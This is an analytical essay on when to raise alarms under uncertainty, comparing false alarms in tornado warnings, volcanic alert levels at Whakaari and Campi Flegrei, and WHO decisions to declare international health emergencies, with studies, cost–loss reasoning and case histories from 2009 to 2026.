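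Most people thought false alarms were rare, although the official false alarm ratio in most of the areas was over 50%. Asked to rate how common false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2. The official ratio did not predict these answers once the researchers controlled for other factors, and the answers did not predict whether people took shelter. If false alarms had taught people to distrust warnings, those who thought false alarms were common would probably have taken shelter less often.

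The 804 interviews are also weaker evidence than a sample of that size would usually provide. Everyone in a county has the same official ratio, so the study in effect compares 17 places, each with a different storm. Some storms produced violent tornadoes and others produced none, but the regression did not include storm strength. If the counties with high ratios had weaker storms, people there may have seen less reason to shelter. Only 11% of the households in the sample gave an interview. Trainor and colleagues urge caution and say that other researchers need to corroborate the result.

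Lim and colleagues did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings in four online surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the Southeast in 2016. Respondents estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39% on average, while the true average was about 87%. Their estimates had almost no correlation with the true ratios. The true ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past alert, and respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often.

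Too little data alone does not explain this null result. The significance levels that Lim and colleagues report imply that a ten-point rise in the true ratio changed the odds of acting by between a 6% fall and a 15% rise, a range that excludes an 18% fall. However, the surveys relied on people's memories of past alerts, which may be less accurate than answers given within weeks of a storm.

Warnings are infrequent, which is another reason to doubt that small differences in the local ratio change behaviour. Lim's respondents lived in counties that averaged about 12 or 13 warnings over five years, so a ten-point difference in the ratio meant roughly one extra false alarm in that time, which few people would notice. Official false alarms also differ from those people experience. Someone who sees a tornado pass just outside the warning area may think the forecasters were right, and someone inside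 the area but far from a confirmed tornado may think they were wrong.

Trainor and colleagues found that people disagree about what "false alarm" means. About 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out wrong, 35% described one that forecasters or others had no good reason to give, and 7% mentioned tests or faulty sirens. In Lim's surveys, 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 44% also said they would be more critical of it. Relief and gratitude increased most after a false alarm. Respondents were answering about an imagined event, so they may have sounded more patient than they are.

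Both surveys cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, reduced trust in the Weather Service, and people with less trust had weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. A service that raises its threshold to preserve trust may also lose some by missing more tornadoes.

### Stating the probability

A laboratory experiment can avoid confounding from differences between places by randomly assigning people to more or fewer false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. LeClerc's dissertation details what appears to be the same experiment, with 354 students in the analysis. Salting cost 1,000, and leaving the roads untreated cost 5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing. By the cost–loss rule, salting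 was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 20%.

Each student received computer-generated advice for 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. Different groups got advice based on different thresholds, and some students in each group also saw the probability of freezing.

| Advice to salt at or above | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
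| 10% | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students' choices matched the advice no more often than those of a control group who never saw it. Students trusted the advice least and made the worst decisions when it produced the most false alarms, which supports the cry-wolf theory. But raising the threshold soon stopped helping. At 40%, the advice missed most of the freezing nights and compliance fell to its lowest level, though trust did not. Students who salted at a 35% chance of freezing went against the advice at that threshold, but their choice was correct under the cost–loss rule. LeClerc and Joslyn found that lowering the false alarm rate slightly had no significant effect on compliance or decision quality.

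Showing students the probability of freezing helped more than changing the threshold. It reduced the average expected cost per night from 1,052 to 1,002, while the best threshold change, from 10% to 30%, saved 44. The best possible strategy cost 920. Students who saw the probability also trusted the advice more and followed it more often. One possible reason is that a number makes clear that a forecast of a 25% chance of freezing wasn't wrong just because the night stayed mild.

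These students made 60 decisions in a row, quickly learned the result of each, and had only a few dollars at stake. Few people get that many tornado warnings in a decade, and a family deciding whether to shelter may be risking their lives. The experiment shows that frequent false alarms can reduce trust, but forecasters can't use it to predict how many people will ignore the next siren.

### Grading warnings by expected damage

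After Joplin, the Weather Service also introduced warnings graded by the damage forecasters expect. Grading allows a low threshold for an ordinary warning and a higher one for the strongest wording. In principle, this suits tornadoes, since most are weak and the service detects strong ones more often. But violent tornadoes are so rare that most top-level warnings could still be false alarms. People also still need to shelter when they get an ordinary warning. If they wait for the strongest wording, grading will have raised the threshold at which they act.

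Forecasters can also use weak evidence by sending an early notice to fewer people. In March 2025, with help from a new computer forecasting system, they alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a tornado rated 3 on the damage scale. NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* (2025), the annual review from the government's severe storms laboratory, says this may have saved dozens of lives. This is a single success reported by the laboratory itself, and its value as a guide depends on how many similar alerts were false alarms. Still, having responders prepare for two hours is much less disruptive than having a whole county shelter in basements for that long.

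### Dangers too rare for a run of false alarms

The tornado studies concern people who may get several warnings in a few years. If asteroid notices like the one for 2024 YR4 come once in 50 years, nobody will get enough of them to learn from experience to ignore them. The casualty and survey results therefore give little reason to raise the threshold for a very rare danger. However, none of the studies measured the effect of a single widely reported false alarm, so they can't show that one is harmless.

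Faulty equipment can cause a run of false alarms in a single community. In the town of Carnation, an evacuation alarm has gone off repeatedly without cause. Nautilus' *Crying wolf in an age of alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. This is an anecdote, but the residents had good reason to doubt the alarm, because its repeated failures were evidence that the equipment was faulty. When a calibrated 1% warning comes to nothing, however, that is almost no evidence about the quality of the forecast.

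People may well appreciate that difference if someone explains it. LeClerc cites research showing that drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause, and field studies in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. Publishing the probability is one way to explain the difference in advance. However, the salting experiment used chances of freezing from 8% to 51%, and LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat a probability close to zero as no risk. A public notice of a 1% danger may therefore need to include advice on what to do as well as the probability.

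## Volcanic alert levels during long unrest

Volcanic unrest can last for decades before the volcano erupts or goes quiet, whereas a tornado warning expires within the hour. Most observatories describe a volcano's condition with an alert level, which scientists choose by judgement. They may have to keep it at a middle level for years without knowing whether they will next raise or lower it.

### How scientists choose a level

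Rising magma cracks rock, lifts the ground and gives off gas, so observatories track small earthquakes, ground movement and gas emissions. These signals are ambiguous, because underground hot water and steam can also cause them, and magma often stops before it reaches the surface. Scientists therefore consider all the signals together. GNS Science, the institute that monitored New Zealand's volcanoes, did this at weekly meetings, according to the High Court judgment in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (Moore, 2025).

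American observatories use four levels. The definitions below follow the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Normal | Background activity, no eruption |
| Advisory | Unrest above the known background, or activity that has dropped from a higher level but could pick up again |
| Watch | Escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption at an uncertain time, or an eruption that poses limited hazards |
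| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected |

A volcano at Advisory may be becoming more active or less active. It can also erupt without first being raised to Watch. Mauna Loa in Hawaii was at Advisory on 26 November 2022, when Big Island Video News (2022) published an explanation of the alert levels by scientists there. The volcano began erupting late the next night, and the scientists raised the alert level directly to Warning.

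New Zealand has six volcanic alert levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 3 to 5 apply only during an eruption, so the highest level a volcano can reach beforehand is 2, for moderate to heightened unrest.

### State, forecast and response

An alert level can describe what a volcano is doing now, forecast what it will do, or require a response. New Zealand's levels describe a volcano's present state. Moore notes that they have no explicit link to forecasts, although a rise from 1 to 2 implies that an eruption has become more likely. Scientists can set such a level even when they have little idea what will happen next. But anyone deciding whether to go near the volcano has to work out the danger separately.

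The American Watch and Warning levels include a forecast. The forecast has to be vague when the outlook is unclear, so the definition of Watch leaves the timing of an eruption open.

If raising the alert level triggers an evacuation, scientists who are unsure have a reason not to raise it, and the level may no longer match the volcano's activity. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) describes how this happened at Sinabung, Indonesia, in 2013. Ash was rising 7 to 10 km, but the authorities kept the volcano below the top level because few people on the ground were at risk. They waited to raise it until a lava dome was likely to collapse, to keep evacuations in proportion to the danger. This was a reasonable way to decide on evacuations, but the level understated how active the volcano was.

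Separating the two decisions avoids this problem. Scientists can publish the volcano's state, and officials can decide at what state each group must leave, since a farmer 10 km away and a tourist in the crater need different thresholds.

### Guadeloupe and Nevado del Ruiz

In July 1976 steam explosions began at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Scientists disagreed about whether magma was rising. One team reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would be a sign of magma, but later analysis did not support that finding. On 15 August the authorities ordered more than 70,000 people to leave, and most stayed away for over three months. They returned after an international panel judged a dangerous eruption unlikely. No major eruption followed, and the explosions killed nobody.

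Unrest began at Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, in late 1984. A hazard map released in October 1985 showed the town of Armero in the path of possible mudflows. When ash fell on the afternoon of 13 November, local radio told residents to stay calm, and nobody ordered an evacuation in time. That evening an eruption melted part of the summit ice. Mudflows reached Armero about two and a half hours later and killed more than 20,000 people there.

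Guadeloupe was a false alarm and Armero a missed warning, but the cases differed in when people needed to leave as well as in how cautious the authorities were. The people of Guadeloupe had to leave home for months because nobody could say when an eruption might come, whereas the people of Armero could have stayed at home until Ruiz erupted and then walked to higher ground. A fixed rule to sound the alarm as soon as the eruption began, with a reliable way to get the warning to the town, would have saved most of them without a long evacuation. In Guadeloupe, the length of the evacuation is easier to criticise than the decision to order it, because the authorities had not agreed how much evidence they needed to end it.

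### Whakaari, 2019

Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand that tour companies visited by boat and helicopter. GNS raised its alert level from 1 to 2 on 18 November 2019, and the tours continued. When the volcano erupted on 9 December, 47 people were on the island. Twenty-two died and the other 25 were injured. The steam explosion sent a surge of gas, ash and rock over the crater floor in less than a minute, so an alarm sounded when the eruption began would have been no use there.

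Level 2 carried no instruction to stay away. At an inquest in 2026, the former director of a helicopter company said the company had relied too much on the alert levels (Tourism Ticker, 2026). White Island Tours, the main operator, took a GNS bulletin issued six days before the eruption as reassurance that its tours could continue. Three survivors had told the inquest in 2025 that they had not understood the risks. A court-appointed expert said tourists should not go to Whakaari at all, because steam explosions can occur with little or no warning.

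GNS used its observations to set safe distances for its own staff in late 2019. According to the trial judge, Thomas (2023), in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited*, the company that sold access to the island told investigators that it did not know about these distances. Nobody was clearly responsible for setting limits for visitors. A regional plan gave civil defence authorities the job of assessing risk, but Thomas found that the plan did not make clear whether it applied every day or only during heightened unrest and eruptions.

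The workplace safety regulator charged 13 defendants. Five tour companies and GNS pleaded guilty, and courts dismissed the charges against six others. GNS's plea concerned its own workers, and a court dismissed a separate charge against it over the safety of other people. The remaining defendant was Whakaari Management, the company that sold access. Thomas convicted it in 2023 for failing to obtain a proper risk assessment, and said the GNS bulletins did not count as one. He later fined it just over NZ$1 million and ordered it to pay victims NZ$4.88 million. Moore quashed the conviction in February 2025, holding that the company did not owe the duty in question because it granted access but did not manage or control the tours. The ruling did not depend on whether it was safe to take visitors at level 2.

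### How often levels rise before an eruption

Winson and colleagues checked alert levels against 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. For each eruption, they compared the alert levels during the 30 days before it and during the eruption itself with the date it began, then sorted the results into five groups.

| Group | What happened to the level | Eruptions |
|---|---|---|
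| Missed | It did not rise before or during the eruption | 75 |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption began | 76 |
| Premature | It rose but came down before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost | It rose beforehand, but not to the highest level | 28 |
| Timely | It rose in steps to a suitably high level | 10 |

They count the last two groups, 19% of eruptions, as accurate. The share was about 30% for larger eruptions. It was also higher at volcanoes where magma must break through solid rock (29%) than at those with an open vent (15%), probably because breaking rock produces stronger signals. Small steam explosions like the one at Whakaari may give scientists no reason to raise the level.

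Judging from the published percentages, observatories also raised the level in about 59 other cases without an eruption in the next 30 days. Winson and colleagues count all of these alerts as accurate because reports showed that the unrest was real. This brings the share of accurate alerts to 55%, which excludes the 75 eruptions missed because there was no alert. Including them lowers the share to about 38%.

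If an alert level describes a volcano's present state, it makes sense to count every alert without an eruption as accurate. But an observatory could then improve its score by raising the level more often, even if its forecasts were poor. Judged as forecasts, about 60% of the alerts issued ahead of time were false alarms. American tornado warnings have a higher share of false alarms, but tornado forecasters also warn of more than half of all tornadoes in advance.

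Alerts before eruptions became more common over time, as did alerts without an eruption. Many of the missed and late cases date from before 2000, and in most years from 2004 the level rose before more than 20% of eruptions. Observatories may have acquired better instruments or become more willing to raise the level on the same evidence. Winson and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they did not know how monitoring had changed at each volcano. They recommend raising levels more freely, since late alerts far outnumbered premature ones.

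The study leaves out Italy and Iceland for lack of usable records, and it does not measure whether anyone acted on the alerts. Whakaari in 2019 would count as a success under the study's rule because GNS raised the alert level three weeks before the eruption.

### Event trees and computed thresholds

An event tree breaks a forecast into a chain of questions and gives each answer a probability that depends on the answers before it. In an invented example, scientists judge that there is

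- a 50% chance that the unrest comes from rising magma
- if so, a 10% chance that the magma erupts within a month
- if it erupts, a 60% chance that the eruption is explosive
- if it is explosive, a 40% chance that hot flows reach the town.

The chance that hot flows reach the town within a month is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 1.2%. If the volcano then releases more of the gases typical of fresh magma, scientists might raise the first factor from 0.5 to 0.8 and the second from 0.1 to 0.2, which would bring the chance to 3.8%.

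The starting probabilities usually come from the history of the volcano and of others like it. Experts decide in advance which readings count as abnormal and how far each should shift the probabilities. Some versions give each branch a range instead of a single probability, so that the result also shows how uncertain the scientists are.

The tree also shows where a disagreement matters. In Guadeloupe, scientists disagreed about the first branch, whether magma was rising. If one team had put the chance at 90% and another at 10%, with the other invented figures unchanged, the first would have calculated a 2.2% risk to the town and the second 0.24%. If an evacuation costs 1% of the loss it would avoid, only the first team should recommend one under the cost–loss rule. Officials would then know to ask the scientists about the rising magma, although the calculation would not settle the dispute.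 Any one volcano also erupts too rarely for scientists to check easily whether the probabilities are calibrated.

Winson and colleagues cite several proposals to combine such probabilities with cost–benefit analysis, so that officials can set the evacuation threshold before a crisis. In the Hindustan Times' *Earlier volcano warnings could mean more false alarms*, researchers describe a more recent machine-learning system that uses ground vibrations to estimate the chance of an eruption in the next 48 hours. On Whakaari data not used in training, the system anticipated four of five eruptions and gave false warnings on about 15 days a year. Closing the island on those days would stop tours for about 4% of the year. Across five volcanoes, the researchers estimate that acting on the forecasts could reduce preventable losses by 30–90%. However, five eruptions is a small sample, and anticipating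 four of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to almost 100%.

### Holding a middle level for years

Forecasts of this kind need instruments near the volcano, which Whakaari no longer has. After the regulator laid charges, Whakaari Management withdrew GNS's permission to visit, so GNS could no longer maintain its equipment. 1XX's *Gas Emissions Continue to Decline at Whakaari* (2026) reports that emissions were still declining in August 2026, but that GNS's successor kept the level at 2 because it had no monitoring on the island. According to GeoNet's *Volcanic Activity Bulletins*, the volcano erupted again that October, and scientists lowered the level to 2 once the eruption had stopped. Holding the level was a sensible precaution, but the public can't tell a level 2 that reflects missing data from one based on strong unrest.

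Campi Flegrei, a volcanic basin 10 to 12 km across on the edge of Naples, is well monitored. It last erupted in 1538, and the ground has been rising since 2005. Italy raised the volcano's alert level from green to yellow in 2012 and has kept it there. In 2025 the authorities divided the country's four alert colours into six phases. The table shows the current phase and the two above it, combining accounts in Il Fatto Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei, c'è l'Allerta Gialla Fase 2* (2026) and Fanpage's *Allerta vulcanica ai Campi Flegrei, cosa significano i livelli e le fasi*.

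| Phase | State of the volcano | Chance of moving towards eruption | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow 2 | Medium disequilibrium | Medium-low | More monitoring, drills and public information |
| Orange 1 | Strong disequilibrium | Medium | National emergency; hospitals, care homes and prisons move out; residents may leave voluntarily |
| Orange 2 | Very strong disequilibrium | Medium-high | People leave the most exposed areas; officials prepare to empty the whole danger zone |

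Each phase combines a description of the volcano's current state, a forecast and a set of required actions, and these can conflict. Suppose the ground starts rising twice as fast, but scientists attribute this to hot fluids and think an eruption is no more likely. The volcano's state would fit orange and the forecast would fit yellow, and choosing orange would require evacuating the hospitals.

A magnitude 4.7 earthquake at Campi Flegrei on 31 July 2026 was the strongest there since modern instruments arrived in the 1970s. The alert level was still yellow, phase 2, on 24 August, according to La Mia Finanza's *Vesuvio e Campi Flegrei* (2026). By the end of October the ground in Pozzuoli, the town at the centre of the basin, had risen about 1.7 metres since 2005 and was higher than in the 1982–84 crisis, which ended without an eruption. MeteoWeb's *Campi Flegrei, velocità di sollevamento stabile,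 34cm da gennaio 2025* (2026) reports that the observatory's bulletin for 16–22 November described a steady rise of about 10 mm a month and no sign of significant short-term change.

Between 2012 and 2025, a single colour covered both a weak disturbance and a much stronger one. The new phases let officials report a deterioration without triggering the measures that come with orange, which also makes it easier to put off moving to orange.

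Lowering the alert level would be hard to defend while the ground keeps rising, and even a pause in the uplift might not justify it. According to figures in Zon's *Eruzione ai Campi Flegrei*, the ground at Campi Flegrei rose about 10 metres between 1430 and 1503, but the eruption came 35 years later. The national geophysics institute advises caution in drawing lessons from this one documented case.

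The institute has published estimates that, if Campi Flegrei erupts, there is a 60% chance of a small explosive eruption, 25% of a medium one and 4% of a large one, which leaves 11% for non-explosive eruptions. The public has only the phrase "medium-low" for the more important probability, that the volcano will erupt at all. The annual chance of a large explosive eruption is 0.04% if that phrase means 1% a year and 0.4% if it means 10%.

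About half a million people live in the area, so a move to orange would be very disruptive. The experts who advise on the level also know that a wrong reassurance can lead to prosecution. In 2012 an Italian court convicted seven participants in a meeting of the same national risk commission over statements made before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, although an appeal court cleared six of them two years later. These pressures discourage both raising and lowering the level, so leaving it unchanged may be the safest choice for the people who set it. No public evidence shows that either pressure has decided the level at Campi Flegrei, and the scientific evidence may be enough by itself to justify yellow.

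Earthquakes and gas are already doing harm without an eruption. Pipitone (2026) reports in *Decreto Campi Flegrei, un miliardo ma dilazionato in 10 anni* that 1,862 households in Pozzuoli alone were still out of their homes, according to figures given to parliament in September. A government decree in November committed about €1 billion over ten years. A residents' committee objects that the decree offers too little to displaced people and businesses, and opposes the forced relocation of public housing near the Solfatara crater.

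The observatory's director, Lucia Pappalardo, told parliament that carbon dioxide can build up to lethal levels indoors, so the farther people move from this area the better, though she supports voluntary relocation. Infostart's *Már egy embermagasságnyit emelt a város egy részén* (2026) describes a debate that has widened from whether the volcano will erupt to how long thousands of people can go on living near the crater. Officials can use gas readings and building damage to decide how long people can stay, without changing the alert colour for the whole basin.

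## Declaring international health emergencies on early data

An outbreak of a new disease can develop much faster than most volcanic unrest, and known cases can increase tenfold in a week. Governments have to decide whether to warn one another before doctors know how many people are ill. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every state, a government decides whether to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak, and WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern.

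### Notifying WHO

The Regulations give governments four questions to ask about an outbreak or other health event:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO of an event if it answers yes to any two of the four questions in WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. The annex also lists four diseases that governments must always report: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza.

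The threshold for notification is low, because an unusual disease that may well cross a border can meet it before anyone knows how deadly it is. The fourth question is odd because the prospect of trade restrictions counts towards the duty to notify but also gives a government a reason not to.

Governments have 48 hours to assess urgent reports and another 24 to notify WHO, according to slides by PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. The 24 hours start only after the assessment, so a government that assesses slowly can still meet the 24-hour limit. In proposals that WHO (2023) compiled, India, New Zealand and the United States wanted to add the 48-hour limit to the article on notification. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) amended the article without adding that limit.

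A government that can't yet answer the four questions should still consult WHO. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, such as a newspaper or a foreign laboratory, it asks the government about it, and the government has 24 hours to reply. WHO normally doesn't share what a government tells it with other states until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or has evidence that control measures are likely to fail. This confidentiality helps limit the harm a country may suffer by notifying WHO.

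Notifying WHO can require political approval. In Britain, the office that contacts WHO seeks the health ministry's sign-off even for a confirmed case of a listed disease, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. If doctors strongly suspect such a disease, the office may discuss the case with WHO before a laboratory confirms it.

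### Declaring an emergency

The second threshold, for declaring an international emergency, is much higher. The Regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. They set no minimum number of cases or deaths. The Director-General consults the affected government, but that government cannot veto a declaration. A committee of outside experts gives advice, which the Director-General can reject. In July 2022, nine members of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration and six supported it, and the Director-General declared an emergency two days later.

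PAHO averages about 1,000 relevant signals, 35 new events and five rapid risk assessments a month. That is more than 400 new events a year, whereas WHO has declared only nine emergencies since the current Regulations took effect in 2007. As with the low-burden notice and high-burden action described earlier, most cases that cross the lower threshold never reach the higher one.

A declaration has modest legal effects. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding and expire after three months unless extended. A declaration causes harm mainly because of how others react to it. Airlines cancel flights, tourists stay away and governments close borders, often against WHO's advice.

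### Why early fatality figures mislead

The question about seriousness is often the hardest of the four to answer early. The usual measure is the case fatality ratio, the number of deaths divided by the number of known cases.

Doctors tend to find the severe cases first. If ten of the first 100 known patients die, the fatality ratio among known cases is 10%. If blood tests later show that 5,000 people had caught the disease, only 0.2% of those infected died.

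The 2009 influenza pandemic shows how large this error can be. On 29 April, WHO reported 26 confirmed cases in Mexico, including seven deaths, a fatality ratio of 27%. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that about 61 million people in the United States fell ill in the first year and 12,500 of them died, or 0.02%. The 95% confidence interval for the Mexican figure, roughly 12% to 48%, is far above the later estimate. The interval accounts only for random sampling variation, and these patients were not a random sample.

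The size of the opposite error, from deaths still to come, depends on how fast the epidemic is growing. Suppose the number of cases doubles every *T* days, and patients who die do so *d* days after officials count them as cases. The deaths so far then come from the smaller number of cases *d* days ago, so

ratio today = final ratio × 2<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>

If 2% of known patients die, each two weeks after diagnosis, and cases double every week, the ratio of deaths to known cases is only 0.5%. It rises to 2% when the epidemic stops growing, although the disease is no deadlier than before. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, WHO's early figure was about 4%. By the end, 774 of 8,096 patients had died, or 9.6%.

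Both errors can occur at once. Suppose officials in the last example find only one in ten infections, and everyone they miss survives. Then 2% of known patients will eventually die, but only 0.2% of everyone infected. Today's ratio of 0.5% is a quarter of the rate a hospital should use to plan for its patients, and two and a half times the rate someone should use to predict deaths in the whole population.

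More case reports of the same kind don't fix this, so it is better to test everyone in a group, whether or not they feel ill. In February 2020, Japanese authorities tested nearly everyone on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, and about half of the roughly 700 people who tested positive had no symptoms at the time. The same month, the Chinese province of Hubei widened its case definition to include patients doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, which added more than 13,000 cases in a day.

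### Three declarations

| | First report to WHO | Emergency declared | Known at the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | Mid-April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | A few dozen confirmed cases in North America |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths in four countries |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries |

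In 2009 WHO could declare an emergency, and it also had a separate six-phase scale for influenza. The upper phases depended on how far a new virus had spread between people, and phase 6, a pandemic, required community outbreaks in at least two of WHO's six regions. WHO moved to phase 6 on 11 June, when it had reports of nearly 29,000 confirmed cases and 144 deaths. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, described the pandemic as moderate, but the scale did not measure severity.

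Many governments had written their pandemic plans for a much deadlier bird flu and tied their actions to WHO's pandemic phases. Some European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. Because the phases measured spread, the declaration set off spending that made sense only for a severe disease. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the waste of public money and the unjustified fear. Critics also pointed out that some of WHO's influenza advisers had ties to drug companies.

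In 2011, a review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for failing to give a consistent account of severity. It also called for simpler pandemic phases. In 2013, WHO cut the phases to four and advised governments to act on their own risk assessments.

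Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the pandemic, while later estimates range from 150,000 to 575,000. That is similar to a normal influenza season, but more of the dead were under 65. The criticism is more convincing against the automatic spending than against the emergency declaration in April, when WHO had alarming reports from Mexico and little other information.

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people, critics complained instead that WHO had acted too late. The first patient probably fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. New cases declined in April and May, and earlier Ebola outbreaks had died out in remote areas, so this one seemed to be ending too. By late June, the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency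 for another six weeks.

Ebola was already known to be deadly, so unstable estimates of severity can't explain this delay. Internal messages that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June 2014 but worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. In 2015, an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, called the delay unjustifiable and recommended a level of alert below an emergency, so that WHO could call for help sooner.

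The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. Its members knew that the virus could pass between people, but they were evenly divided on whether to declare an emergency. Several thought it was too early to do so when the only choice was yes or no, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. A week later, confirmed cases had risen more than tenfold and the virus was spreading between people in several countries outside China. The committee then supported a declaration.

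Waiting a week for confirmation did no harm with asteroid 2024 YR4, but confirmed COVID-19 cases were doubling about every two days, partly because testing was increasing. An independent panel led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, former leaders of Liberia and New Zealand, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did. The panel was at least as critical of what followed. Many governments did little in February and took strong measures only after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time. The slow response to the declaration therefore lost almost six weeks, much more than the delay in making it.

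### One level or several

A yes-or-no declaration is simple and avoids argument over which alert level applies. But if it is the only formal alarm, WHO has to choose between an expensive step and none at all, so it tends to wait. The Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 shows how this can distort the emergency committee's advice. In April 2019 the committee saw no added benefit in a declaration, although added benefit is not a criterion in the Regulations. In June, after more than 1,400 deaths and the first cases in Uganda, it again advised against one, partly because of the likely damage to the Congolese economy. WHO declared an emergency in July, days after a case in Goma, a city with an international airport.

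An intermediate alert level would have let these committees call for help with fewer drawbacks. It would probably have been most useful for Ebola in June 2014 and for COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, when the case for some kind of warning was strong.

However, WHO could already warn governments without declaring an emergency. It had been publishing notices about Ebola since March 2014, and they did not bring enough help. An intermediate alert level would have to release money or send staff, or governments could ignore it as easily as they ignored the notices. It would also give a committee under pressure an easy middle option, like the yellow level at Campi Flegrei. The influenza phases of 2009 are weaker evidence against graded alerts, because their main fault was that they measured only spread.

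The amendments that governments adopted in 2024 add a new highest level of alert. They don't include the intermediate alert or the regional emergencies that governments considered during the negotiations.

### The pandemic emergency

The amendments took effect in September 2025, though some states got an extra year, as WHO (2024) explained in a letter to governments. The United States rejected them. To be a pandemic emergency, an outbreak must first qualify as an international emergency and come from a communicable disease. It must also meet four conditions:

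- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems there, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

The second condition answers the main complaint about 2009, because wide spread alone is no longer enough. The 2009 influenza might have failed this condition, since most health systems coped. But the Director-General can act on a high risk, and the reports from Mexico in April 2009 would have made that risk look considerable. Early errors in the fatality ratio can therefore still affect the decision. The World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to develop a method for assessing risk for both levels, but the definitions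 contain no numbers.

The higher level adds little under the Regulations alone, because WHO can already issue temporary recommendations, and must help countries obtain vaccines and medicines, in an ordinary international emergency. A separate pandemic agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, would require participating manufacturers to make part of their production available to WHO in a pandemic emergency. It was not yet open for signature in February 2026 because governments were still negotiating an annex, according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. If the agreement takes effect, countries short of vaccine will have a strong reason to press for the higher level, and manufacturers may have a reason to resist it.

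WHO first had to choose between the two levels in May 2026, during an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola, in Congo and Uganda. Doctors in Uganda took a sample from a patient on 11 May, and a laboratory found the virus in it on 15 May (WHO, 2026). A second patient, with no apparent link to the first, tested positive the next day. Early on 17 May the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. He said in a speech that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee (WHO, 2026).

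WHO declared the emergency on poor data. Its *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo, and acknowledges significant uncertainty about the true number of infections. The statement at first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the capital, but WHO removed it the same day because a second test was negative. The removal didn't affect the decision, since the two cases in Uganda already proved international spread.

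WHO treated the gaps in the data as a reason to act. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that teams were finding only a small part of the outbreak, because when testing keeps up with an epidemic, most people tested usually do not have the disease.

The committee met two days later and agreed with the declaration. It rated the risk as high in Congo and the region but low for the world, as Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* reports. WHO thus already gives a graded assessment alongside its yes-or-no decision.

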